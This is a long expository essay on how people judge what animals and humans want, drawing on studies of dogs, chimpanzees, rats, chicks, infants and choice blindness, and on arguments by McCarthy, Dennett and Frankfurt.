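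A dog that wants to go out may wait calmly for an hour or be in distress within minutes. The difference can matter a great deal to someone deciding how long to leave it indoors. To tell how the dog feels, its owner would have to look for other signs, such as panting, trembling or refusing food, and know something about what they mean in dogs.

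## How to check whether an animal wants something

The simplest way to check whether a dog wants to go out is to open the door. An owner who thinks it does is probably right if the dog trots onto the lawn and comes back ten minutes later to sleep, and probably wrong if it stays on the mat and stares at the biscuit tin. Worsley and O'Hara relied partly on this kind of check, inferring what a dog had wanted from what made it stop gesturing.

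You can't always tell whether a dog wants to go out by opening the door. A dog that has gone out at eight every evening for years may go out tonight only out of habit. If the dog stays on the mat, an owner who is convinced it wanted to go out can say that it did until it felt the cold air, and she may be right. To find out, she would need to know how this dog behaves at other times, or change something and see what the dog does.

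### What the keepers at Yerkes knew

*Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946), by the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, describes an attempt to do without everyday mental words. For two years, staff at the Yerkes Laboratories of Primate Biology, where Hebb worked with the chimpanzees, tried to describe the adult animals' temperaments without using any human terms. In a formal experiment, they recorded what each chimpanzee did and hoped that the differences between the animals would emerge from the records. They got an almost endless list of specific acts in which they could find no order. When they used frankly human words for emotions and attitudes, they could describe each animal quickly, and a newcomer who had heard the descriptions could handle the chimpanzees more safely than without them.

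Hebb was writing about emotions and attitudes, such as anger, shyness and friendliness, not wants. The problem was much the same, though, because a chimpanzee can show friendliness in as many ways as a dog can show that it wants to go out. Hebb did not count the injuries to newcomers with and without the descriptions, and a better way of sorting the acts might have revealed an order that the staff had missed. His report is still worth taking seriously as the testimony of people who had watched all but two of the 30 adolescent and adult chimpanzees daily for between 6 and 19 years.

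The staff called one of these animals, Bimba, friendly but quick-tempered, and said that another, Pati, hated people. Both attacked people, and nobody could reliably tell one animal's attacks from the other's. They differed in how they behaved the rest of the time, when Bimba sought out petting and Pati seldom made any friendly move. Hebb concluded that people name an animal's emotion by comparing what it is doing with how it usually behaves, often without noticing. Likewise, a keeper who calls a chimpanzee shy for backing away from a stranger implies that it doesn't back away from people it knows, which he could not have learned from watching it once.

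At first the staff thought they could see the difference in the attacks themselves. They remembered Bimba as attacking openly, after a movement she might have taken for a threat or teasing, and Pati as attacking by stealth. But a record of the attacks showed that Bimba attacked without cause more often than Pati did, and that she fairly often lured people within reach by seeming friendly. Hebb thought the number of her attacks meant little, because a friendly animal gets more chances to attack. Although the staff had known both animals for years, they had remembered the attacks to fit what they already thought of each animal.

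Despite the record, the staff went on attributing Bimba's unprovoked attacks to anger, and one caretaker explained that Bimba was quick to resent "a fancied lack of attention". Hebb admitted that the staff decided on anger first and then supposed a cause to fit it. Their reasoning was uncomfortably close to that of the visitor who explains everything a dog does by saying it hopes for a biscuit.

Hebb replied that the staff did not use these words at random. He reported that they declined to name an emotion more often than they named one. They would not say why Kambi was occasionally aggressive, because her behaviour as a whole had no consistency, and they just called her a "screw-ball". Frank had always been friendly, but one day he spent two or three minutes getting a good grip on an attendant's forearm through the wire and then bit into it. The staff discussed this repeatedly without settling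 on an emotion to explain it. They also would not name the attitude of Shorty, who scratched or bit people as they came near but calmed down almost at once if they let him examine their skin or clothes.

These refusals show that the staff had standards, but not that the standards were good. The staff were probably right to hold back in Frank's case. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett later argued that wants and beliefs explain what an animal does across a whole class of situations, and in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) he called one-off episodes "uninterpretable". If a dog scratched at the door only once in its life, its owner would have the same difficulty interpreting it.

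Hebb's best example of a judgement that somebody could check was that a chimpanzee called Soda was hiding her fear. In an experiment on fear, a researcher repeatedly brought a box to the front of her cage, fed her, and opened the lid for 30 seconds to show her something that might frighten her. At first she fled from the things that frightened other chimpanzees. Later she took the food, walked about ten feet away without apparent haste, and sat watching the infants next door. She did this only in the experiment. Twice, when the lid fell shut by accident, she jumped back much more violently than she did at such noises at other times. We would expect her to be jumpy if she was hiding her fear, but not if she was bored.

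### Morgan's dog at the garden gate

Morgan's canon is the standard warning against reading too much into such behaviour. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set it out in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), where he wrote that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by one lower on the psychological scale. He later added that the rule does not exclude the higher explanation when we have independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

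Morgan's best-known illustration was his own fox terrier, which let itself out of his garden by putting its head under the gate latch and lifting it. Morgan had watched the dog learn to do this. It used to look out at the road through the railings at different places, until one day it happened to raise the latch with its head and the gate swung open. After that it gradually spent less time at the wrong railings, but it took about three weeks before the dog went straight to the right one. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that the dog understood latches.

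The canon therefore counts against saying that the dog worked out how the latch held the gate, but not against saying that it wanted to go out. Morgan himself ascribed that want when he described the dog looking through the railings. He needed it to explain why the dog kept going back to them and why it ran into the road when the gate opened. Under the canon, much as under McCarthy's rule of economy, we should ascribe no more than we need to explain the behavior, but we may still need to ascribe a want.

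The entomologist John Kennedy took a stricter view in *The New Anthropomorphism* (1992). He thought that evolution and upbringing dispose people to see purposes in what animals do, and that many scientists who had stopped describing animals this way openly still thought this way without noticing. He accepted "mock anthropomorphism", in which a biologist speaks of what an animal wants as a quick way of asking what its behaviour is for. He objected when biologists treated the supposed want as the cause of the behaviour, because if they think they already know the cause, they have no reason to look for it.

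Kennedy's warning is compatible with Hebb's report because Hebb was concerned with using words like "hates" to predict what an animal will do, and Kennedy with using them to explain why it does it. A keeper who hears that Pati hates people learns to stay away from the wire, but not what in Pati's upbringing or brain makes her attack. By McCarthy's account, someone who says "The dog wants to go out" is likewise making no claim about mechanism. A physiologist who gave the dog's want as the final explanation of why it scratches would be making the mistake that worried Kennedy.

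### The guilty look

Many owners say their dog looks guilty when it has done something wrong. It lowers its head, turns its eyes away, flattens its ears and slinks off. In 2009 Alexandra Horowitz, a psychologist who studies dogs, published an experiment testing whether this look is related to what the dog has done.

Horowitz filmed 14 dogs at home. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. Horowitz varied whether the dog had a chance to disobey and what the owner believed on returning, so an owner might scold a dog that had left the treat alone or warmly greet one that had eaten it. She counted the behaviours that the owners took to be signs of guilt.

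The dogs showed these signs about as often when they had obeyed as when they had not. They showed more of them when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a larger effect when the dogs had obeyed. Horowitz concluded that the look is a response to the owner and does not show that the dog understands it misbehaved. The experiment was small and does not rule out guilt in dogs, but it shows that the look owners relied on did not indicate whether the dog had disobeyed.

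The owners made this mistake because at home the two possible causes of the look nearly always occur together. A dog that has chewed a shoe usually has an angry owner. Horowitz could tell the causes apart only by producing one without the other.

An owner can also prompt the behaviour she takes as evidence that her dog wants to go out. She may reach for the lead, ask whether the dog wants to go out, and take its jumping as a yes. The dog might have jumped if she had said something unrelated in the same bright tone. She would learn more by sitting still and seeing whether the dog came to fetch her, or by having a friend watch the dog without knowing how long it had been since its last walk.

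### Actions and habits in rats

Horowitz tested a sign, while other psychologists have tested whether an animal acts in a particular way because of what it wants. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson restated a test that they had proposed five years earlier. They held that we should not explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires without experimental evidence that the action depends on both a belief that it will bring about a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome.

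Behaviour that meets both conditions is called goal-directed action. It contrasts with habit, which a situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants what the behaviour used to bring. Suppose a dog scratches at the back door at eight every evening. If this is a habit, the hour and the sight of the door are enough to trigger it, and the dog will scratch even if it has just come back from a two-hour walk and doesn't want to go out again.

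Researchers test for desire by making an outcome less attractive and seeing whether the animal does less to get it. They call this outcome devaluation. In an early example, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then turned some of the rats against the food they had worked for by letting them eat it and injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. They did the same to the other rats with the free food. Finally, they gave all the rats the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing.

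The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because all the rats had been ill. The rats also can't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, because it led to nothing. They must have learned earlier which food the lever produced, and combined this with their new dislike of that food. We would also expect this from the principle of rationality, since an animal that no longer wants the pellets has no reason to do what it believes will get them.

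But these rats did not stop pressing completely, and Dickinson suspected that the remaining presses were habit. In 1982 Christopher Adams tested whether practice makes a difference. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food had made them ill. Those that had made 500 kept pressing much as before, although they too had learned to avoid the food. Anyone who saw one of them pressing and said that it wanted a pellet would have been wrong, and could have found this out by offering it one.

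Later experiments suggest that the effect of practice is less dependable. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of this research, notes that in many studies the animals' actions did not become habits even after extensive training. Garr and Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task*, trained rats to perform a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days and found the two groups equally goal-directed on their overall measure. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, in which repetition also failed to turn people's actions into habits.

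The other half of Adams's finding, that animals with little training work less for something they no longer want, has held up better. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a recent version of the experiment. The researchers trained mice to press a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Then, instead of making the mice ill, they let them drink freely for 45 minutes before a test in which pressing earned nothing. Mice with limited training pressed less if they had just filled up on the flavour they used to earn than if they had filled up on a different one. They had drunk about the same amount either way, so fullness alone doesn't explain the difference.

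An owner could try something similar with her dog at eight o'clock. She might take it for a long walk at seven on some evenings and give it an hour of play indoors on others. If it scratches less after a walk than after indoor play, the scratching probably depends on wanting to go out. If it scratches just as much after a walk, and doesn't go out when she opens the door, she has good reason to call the scratching a habit.

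### When the test itself goes wrong

An animal that doesn't change its behaviour when its needs change may still be acting on a desire rather than out of habit. Heyes and Dickinson gave an example. Suppose that hungry rats learn to do something that gets them sugar solution, and a researcher then makes them thirsty instead. We would expect a drink to be worth more to them now. If they did not change their behaviour, the researcher might conclude that they had not been acting on a desire. But Dickinson and G. R. Dawson had found that rats do adjust to the change from hunger to thirst, provided that they have previously had both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they apparently cannot know how good the solution is for a thirsty rat.

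A young dog might scratch at the door on its first sleety evening, take two steps outside and come straight back in. It may have wanted to go out without knowing what it would be like outside, though its owner might think it had scratched from habit.

A test can also fail because the outcome still appeals to the animal. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have wrongly counted people's goal-directed actions as habits because their experiments did not make the outcome unattractive enough. The owner's walk may have the same problem. If the dog wanted to dig and the walk was all on pavements, it may want to dig just as much after an hour of walking. She can check by opening the door. If the dog still wants the garden, it will go out, but if it scratched from habit, it should have little interest in going.

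### Chicks that chased their food away

A researcher can test the belief by changing what the action does. For *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986), Wayne Hershberger put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, into a long, narrow alley with a food cup. Photocells followed the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. If a chick started 7.6 centimetres from the cup and ran 5 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 10 centimetres and was then 12.6 centimetres away. To reach the food, the chick had to walk 7.6 centimetres away from the cup, which would then catch up with it. For the other chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it for twice the normal distance.

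Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the cup. Sometimes the cup moved alone, and sometimes its visible surroundings moved with it.

| How far the cup moved | What moved | Trials on which the chick reached the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Half as far as the chick | Only the cup | 99% |
| Half as far as the chick | The cup and its surroundings | 94% |
| Twice as far as the chick | Only the cup | 35% |
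| Twice as far as the chick | The cup and its surroundings | 22% |

The unsuccessful chicks kept running toward a cup that moved away from them. When Hershberger turned the motor off at the end, chicks from all four groups reached the cup on at least 96% of trials, so the ones that had failed earlier were able to walk and interested in food.

Hershberger's results were more mixed than the claim, sometimes made by philosophers and psychologists, that these chicks could not learn to walk away from the food. When only the cup moved, nine of the ten chicks at some point managed four successes in a row from the farthest starting place. They did it by heading for a piece of glittering tape on the wall that marked where they and the cup would meet. They then got worse because they began to turn towards the cup too early, and once they had turned they always chased it away. Some seemed to stalk it,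 walking off and pecking at the wall before they turned round and lunged. When the surroundings moved too, half of the chicks never managed four successes in a row even from the nearest starting place. But one chick in that group learned to shuffle sideways with its head up until it was level with the tape, and then to bend down and eat. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials.

Heyes and Dickinson took the chicks' persistence as evidence that a chick's ordinary approach to food doesn't depend on a belief about what approaching will achieve. If it did, the chick should have dropped the belief when approaching stopped working. Hershberger instead thought the chick intends to see the cup get larger, and its legs respond automatically to the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. This response brings the chick to the food in normal surroundings, but sent it the wrong way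 in Hershberger's alley. On his account, the chick has an intention but can't choose the movements that would carry it out.

Neither conclusion gives us a reason to deny that the chicks wanted the food. People who try to draw a line while watching their hand in a mirror find it hard to stop making the wrong movement, even when they understand what is wrong, but they still want to draw the line. The chicks' failure shows how they control their approach, and is a reason not to say that they run at the cup because they have learned that this is how to get it.

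### Allen and Bekoff's objection

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff thought Heyes and Dickinson's test was too strict, and in 1995 they made two general objections to it. They argued that no experiment tests a single hypothesis by itself, because a researcher can always save a claim about an animal's beliefs by changing some other assumption. They also argued that Heyes and Dickinson took too little account of how animals evolved and how they live in the wild. Their book *Species of Mind* (1997) treats animals' states of mind as real features that evolved like kidneys or stomachs, according to Dittrich's (1998) *Book review of Allen & Bekoff (1997) on Cognitive Ethology*.

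They also raised a specific objection about animals that keep doing something after it stops working. Chicks that got food on about 30% of their trials may have succeeded often enough to go on believing that approaching a food bowl gets them food. Hershberger's description gives this some support, because a chick that chased the cup sometimes snatched a beakful as the cup receded. But most of the successes came to chicks that had first moved away from the cup, which should have taught them the opposite.

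Heyes and Dickinson answered with the example of a pigeon. It had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, so it pecked at the signal, as pigeons do. The researchers then withheld the food whenever it pecked. After a number of trials without food, the signal lost its attraction and the pigeon stopped pecking. Because it had stopped, the food came again, the signal regained its attraction, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson said that such a cycle can often continue indefinitely.

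This is a good reply to the specific objection. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, it should have pecked less after getting food by holding back. Instead, getting food without pecking made it start pecking again, which a low but steady rate of success can't explain.

Heyes and Dickinson accepted the first general objection. They said they had never claimed to offer a single decisive experiment, and that an animal may fail the test only because the researcher changed the wrong thing, as with the thirsty rats. But they thought people were much more likely to ascribe beliefs and desires too freely than too cautiously. People naturally see purposes even in a sunflower that turns to face the sun or a mimosa that folds its leaves at a touch. Heyes and Dickinson argued that if researchers could never say when talk of beliefs and desires was unacceptable, nobody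 had reason to believe that it described anything real in animals.

On evolution, they replied that natural selection makes behaviour suit an animal's normal surroundings whether or not the animal understands what it is doing. A chick that runs towards whatever looks like food will eat well in a farmyard, and will look as though it knows that running gets it to the food. We can test whether it knows this only in surroundings where running has some other effect. Allen and Bekoff were right that a looking-glass alley is a strange place to study a chick, but an ordinary alley would not have shown whether the chick knew what running does.

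### Testing what dogs want

Psychologists have run most devaluation experiments on rats, mice and people. Research on dogs addresses the question less directly, but several findings give owners and trainers reason to be careful about what they assume.

A dog that gives up its toy after a successful search may be doing so to go back to searching. *Selecting Dogs for Explosives Detection* calls it a misconception that such a dog can't value the toy much, though people who select working dogs have traditionally thought so. Similarly, a dog that plays tug-of-war may want the rope, or may want to play with the person at the other end. To find out which, a trainer could drop her end. The dog should carry the rope off if it wanted the rope, and push it back into her hand if it wanted the game.

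Some animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, found that pet dogs were willing to do this but did not prefer it. An owner who sees her dog working at a puzzle feeder therefore can't infer that the dog wants the puzzle, unless there is a full bowl beside the feeder.

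Another way to check what an animal wants is to give it a worse reward than usual. If a dog that usually gets liver is given dry biscuit instead, it may try less hard than a dog that has only ever had biscuit, which suggests that it was expecting liver. According to *Successive negative contrast* (de Castro, Baria-Unwalla and Cabrita, 2025), researchers have found this effect in several mammals, but their findings in dogs have been inconsistent. The test therefore isn't yet a reliable way to find out what a particular dog wanted.

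McCarthy proposed a more ambitious experiment in *The Minds of Dogs*. He imagined four dog houses, each with a light and a heater that a dog could work by pressing switches with its nose or foot. A trainer would teach the dog to turn the lights and heaters on and off on command. The switches would not always have the same effect, so the dog would have to keep pressing until it got the result it had been told to produce. McCarthy included this to make sure the dog had learned to bring about a result and not just to make a movement.

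One of the houses would have a cushion, and the dog would prefer that house, other things being equal. It would also prefer a warm house in cold weather. Suppose the dog is lying on the cushion when the weather turns cold, and the heater is on only in another house. The dog could stay and switch on the heater there, which it knows how to do, or it could leave the cushion and walk to the warm house. McCarthy called the second outcome the null result. This was a thought experiment, and he did not report trying it with real dogs.

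If the dog turned on the heater, that would be strong evidence that it wanted to be warm on its cushion and believed the switch would help, because it would be doing for its own comfort what it had previously done only for a trainer. If the dog didn't turn on the heater, the result would be harder to interpret. It would not show that the dog didn't want to be warm, since the dog would have given up its cushion to get warm. As McCarthy writes, there may be "gaps in the connection between preferences and the measures" that an animal will take. He added this remark in 1981, and it is not in his 1978 version.

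McCarthy suggested one possible source of such gaps. A dog lives among people who do inexplicable things and who reward and punish it for reasons it only sometimes understands. He compared this to living among gods and thought it might interfere with learning to do things for oneself. He asked whether a dog that had learned to get a person to turn on the heater, as dogs learn to ask to be let out, would then find it harder to learn to work the switch for itself. If so, a dog that waits at an unlatched door for someone to open it may want to go out as much as Morgan's terrier did, but have learned to rely on people to open doors.

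### "Wanting" in quotation marks

Neuroscientists use the word "wanting" in another way. Kent Berridge puts it in quotation marks to mean a process that makes a reward, or something that signals a reward, attractive and hard to ignore. He also calls this process incentive salience, and the brain chemical dopamine plays a large part in it. He distinguishes it from "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward.

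Berridge and his colleagues found that rats can still "like" sugar when they no longer "want" it. A rat licks its lips when it tastes something sweet and gapes when it tastes something bitter, so researchers can gauge how much it likes a taste even if it doesn't seek out the food. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains would starve beside a bowl of food unless someone fed them. But when sugar touched their tongues, they licked their lips as much as other rats did.

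Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which, as he describes it, involves some idea of the thing wanted and an expectation that it will be good. "Wanting" needs neither, and it can attach to a signal for a reward as well as to the reward itself. This is a natural way to describe the pigeon, which was so strongly drawn to the signal that it pecked even when pecking meant losing the food. It "wanted" the signal without believing that pecking would feed it.

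A dog that has just come back from a long walk may leap up when its owner moves the lead to another hook. The lead may attract the dog even though it has no interest in going out again. In that case, the owner would be wrong to say that the dog wanted another walk, but a neuroscientist could correctly say that the lead had triggered "wanting". Evidence of "wanting" in the brain is therefore not enough to show that an animal wants something in the everyday sense, although the two often occur together.

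### Whether the tests correct the everyday word

One could object that these experimenters have only replaced "wants" with a stricter word of their own. If so, a dog owner could ignore them, as a cook can ignore a botanist who says a tomato is a fruit.

Outcome devaluation is hard to dismiss as a test that depends on a psychologist's definition of wanting. Suppose an owner has said for years that her dog wants to go out at eight. She discovers that the dog scratches at the door just as much after a long walk, and that when she opens the door it looks at the garden and goes back to its bed. She can see that she was wrong about what the dog wanted at eight, because she already assumed that a dog that wanted to go out would usually go when it could, and would be less keen when it had just been out. An outcome devaluation experiment tests these expectations under conditions where an animal acting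 from habit would not meet them.

The belief test uses a narrower concept. Heyes and Dickinson wanted to know when an animal's desire and its belief about what an action will achieve together produce that action. A chick that can't stop running at a retreating cup fails their test. Most people who watched it would still say that it wanted the food, in the usual sense of the word. They might well agree that its running did not result from working out that running would help. If Heyes and Dickinson are right about the chick, they have discovered something about how it pursues what it wants.

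This also limits how much any one failure can show, because each test covers one behaviour and the animal may do other things for other reasons. The dog that scratches from habit at eight may still bring its lead at noon, leave the lead alone on days when it has already been out, and take it to whichever family member has shoes on. Its owner would be right to treat the lead, but not the scratching, as a sign that the dog wants to go out.

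## The same reasoning applied to people

At a dinner party, a woman looks at her watch, stops refilling her glass and moves her handbag onto her lap. Her husband tells the host, "She wants to leave," and the host fetches her coat. Neither man knows what is happening in her brain, and a neurologist at the table would rely on the same signs. McCarthy wrote that we understand human mental processes "only slightly better than a fish understands swimming". People still routinely ascribe wants to one another and act on what they are told.

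McCarthy's point about the dog also applies to the woman. Her husband's remark isn't shorthand for saying that she is looking at her watch, since another guest might show the same want by yawning. It isn't a prediction that she will get up, because she may stay another hour out of politeness. It also doesn't imply that she has thought the words "I want to leave". She may have been listening to a long story, and realise only when her coat arrives that she has wanted to go for some time.

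### Why logic never compels us to ascribe a want

McCarthy remarked that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for humans. He was making a point about logical entailment, which is compatible with the nearly universal belief that people want things. Suppose someone had a complete record of the woman's movements and of every cell in her body, and still declined to say that she wanted anything. He wouldn't have contradicted himself, because the record contains only positions, voltages and chemicals. To get from these to a want, we need a principle that connects them, and he could refuse to accept it.

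Lewis held that if a neural state has the connections that everyday platitudes about wanting describe, it follows that this state is the want, so anyone who understood the word "want" and knew the neural facts would have to accept the ascription. McCarthy's criteria, by contrast, only rank whole schemes of beliefs and goals as better or worse, so choosing a bad scheme is not a contradiction.

Even so, ascribing a want may be the only practical way to say what we know. In the same passage, McCarthy wrote that a reasonably brief statement of what we know about a machine's state may require mental qualities "or qualities isomorphic to them", meaning qualities with the same structure under other names. For example, a host who disapproved of the word "want" could say that his guest was in an exit-seeking condition. He would still be using the concept of a want, because he would have to add that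 this condition sends people to the hall only if they believe their coats are there, that politeness can restrain it, and that it usually ends once they are in the taxi.

### Robots and Martians

McCarthy thought that his robots in the Game of Life would have to ascribe purposes and beliefs to one another, even though they would know all the physics of their world. He thought a robot might get this psychology from its designer, or generalise it from experience and teach it to others. It could also derive the psychology from the physics and the starting state, or do experiments to discover how Life cells make up a robot. Knowing the physics alone would not be enough, since it allows infinitely many robot designs.

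People are in a harder position because, as McCarthy pointed out, we don't know the fundamental physics of our world and can't be sure it has a finite description. Even if we knew the laws, quantum mechanics seems to rule out knowing a starting state precisely, and describing a field exactly seems to require infinite information. We also couldn't work out how a person thinks just from knowing how neurons work, because neurons, like Life cells, can make up any information-processing system. McCarthy concluded that to find out, we must either do psychological experiments or trace the brain's anatomy and the information stored in it.

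These are all limits on what someone can find out or calculate, and the philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection to Dennett that removes them. He imagined Martians who find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. They follow every particle on Wall Street and predict, days ahead, which ink marks will appear on the tape as the closing Dow Jones average, without ever treating anyone as wanting or believing anything. If we have wants only from the point of view of observers who can't do such calculations, then whether we have wants seems to depend on the observer, not just on us.

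Dennett replied that these Martians would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that different physical events can have the same effect. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, or a different broker could have placed it, and the market would have responded the same way. Similarly, someone doesn't understand an engine if he doesn't know that many different devices could serve as its spark plug. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* extends the point to animals. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many stimuli, and it is hard to believe that a physiological account would find anything common to just these cases.

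Dennett also imagined a contest between a Martian and someone from Earth. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and from her side of the conversation the Earthling gathers that her husband will be home within the hour, with his boss and a bottle of wine. He predicts that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only by tracing an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. Unless the Martian has the idea of a want, the Earthling's success will look like magic.

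Dennett admitted that this story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets against an Earthling is already treating him as someone who believes his own prediction and wants to win. He took this to show that creatures that observe, predict and communicate must regard themselves as having beliefs and wants, so the Martians must have these concepts even if they don't apply them to us.

The stockbroker example is the better argument because it shows that wants can mark a real pattern even for an observer who doesn't need them to make predictions. It leaves open whether something else could mark the same pattern. The Martians might group together all the ways of ordering shares by their effect on the market, without supposing that the broker wanted anything. But to explain which rumours, letters and newspaper reports lead to an order, and why the same report leads one broker to buy and another to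 sell, they would need something very like the host's "exit-seeking condition".

### Crackers and broccoli

Children learn to ascribe wants without first learning a definition, as McCarthy noted, and experiments suggest that they begin before most of them can say "want". *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* describes a study in which Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys' positions. Infants of nine months, and less clearly those of five months, looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new position. They showed no such difference when a mechanical grasping device did the reaching. This is some evidence that infants connect a hand's movements with a goal, though looking longer is much less than saying what somebody wants.

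Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested whether children could act on a want that they didn't share. They gave 81 children of about 14 months and 78 of about 18 months a bowl of goldfish-shaped crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. Nearly all the children preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods. With half of the children, she showed delight at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli, and with the other half she did the opposite. She then put her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" without indicating which food she meant.

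The table covers only the children who gave her something.

| Age | What the experimenter liked | Children who gave her that food |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Crackers | 72% |
| 14 months | Broccoli | 12.5% |
| 18 months | Crackers | 76% |
| 18 months | Broccoli | 69% |

The younger children mostly gave her crackers, no matter which food she had liked. Most of the older ones gave her broccoli if she had liked it, although they wouldn't have wanted it themselves. Some of the older children held out food and then snatched it back, but only food that she wanted.

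In the younger group, 68% of the children gave the experimenter nothing, as did 30% of the older group. Only eight of the younger children responded when she had liked broccoli, so the 12.5% is a single child. Results among the 18-month-olds also varied with age, which the table does not show. When the experimenter liked broccoli, the younger half of this group chose correctly half of the time, no better than guessing, while the older half chose correctly 92% of the time.

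The 18-month-olds may instead have given her the food she had liked because they hoped to see her happy face again. Repacholi and Gopnik thought this unlikely, because the children had found her disgust more entertaining and laughed at it. *The Child as Econometrician* accepts their view that children learn about differences in preference from conflicts between people's desires, and makes it more precise.

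About 80% of the 18-month-olds did not yet use a word for desire, such as "want", and those who did were no better at the task. So children can apparently work out what someone wants, and act on it, before they have a word for wanting. If that is right, people don't need a definition of wanting to say "She wants to leave", since they could recognise wants in others before they knew the word.

### When people misdescribe their own choices

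People are often wrong about why they chose something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone who was asked about the position denied that it had made any difference. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people frequently can't observe the causes of their choices, and instead give whatever causes seem plausible.

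The stocking experiment shows a bias in the group, but not which passers-by were mistaken. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They offered a method that could identify which individuals were mistaken.

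*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment with 120 people. An experimenter held up pairs of photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

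Participants noticed at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Adding those who said afterwards that they had noticed brought the figure to no more than 26%. Participants did not notice more often when the two faces were less alike. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others praised the smile of the face they had chosen while holding a picture of a solemn one. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found the explanations equally confident, detailed and emotional whether or not there had been a switch. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out that participants had noticed but were afraid to say so.

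The experiment counts against the idea that people always know their own preferences. A participant who explains why she picked a face that she in fact turned down is wrong about which face she preferred a few seconds earlier, as well as about her reasons.

It is less clear how far this extends to other wants. A preference between two strangers' photographs is usually slight, and nothing in the experiment depended on it. Johansson and colleagues observed that when we reach for a bottle of beer, we very seldom end up holding a glass of milk. Similarly, the guest would notice if her host led her back to the table for another course instead of to the front door. When a preference is faint, there may be no definite want to be wrong about. Dennett held that when someone's behaviour fits no clear pattern, there may be no fact about exactly which desires they have.

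The woman's husband therefore has good reason to believe her when she says she wants to leave, but less reason to believe her explanation. If she blames the stuffy room, he can open a window and see whether she puts down her handbag.

### What people can say about their wants

What a person says is evidence that no dog can give. McCarthy thought an ascription was most satisfying when it also explained the speaker's words as a way of getting what she wants. A guest who says "I'd love to stay" while buttoning her coat presumably wants to leave without offending anyone, which explains both what she says and what she does.

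Language also allows wants that we could hardly ascribe to anyone who didn't speak. Dennett's example is a customer who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette, some French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. We couldn't learn all this just by watching him. But Dennett also warned that words can make a want seem more exact than it was. He imagined a customer who asks for baked beans, and a waiter who replies, "Yes sir. How many?" We often have to name something more specific than we had in mind, and may then start to care about getting exactly that. Davidson and Stich worried about finding the right words for what a dog wants, but a person's own words may not fit her want precisely either.

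People can also give reasons for what they want. Suppose the woman says she wants to leave because the babysitter has to catch the last bus. The host can offer to pay for the babysitter's taxi, and if the woman accepts, she may no longer want to leave. An owner can sometimes change what her dog wants too, but she can't ask it for its reason first. But Dennett noted that someone who says she wants to be comfortable, or not to be in pain, doesn't normally need a further reason.

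A person can also have wants about a distant date. On Monday, the woman can say she wants to leave Saturday's party by ten and book a taxi to make sure she does. Children take longer to learn to predict such wants in someone else than to hand over broccoli. *What will you want tomorrow?* reports that children, unlike adults, mispredict what another person will want in the future.

### Wanting not to want something

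Perhaps the woman wishes she didn't want to leave, because she is ashamed of being bored when the guest of honour is an old friend. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of want a second-order desire, a desire about another desire. McCarthy's smoker who wishes he didn't want a cigarette also has a second-order desire.

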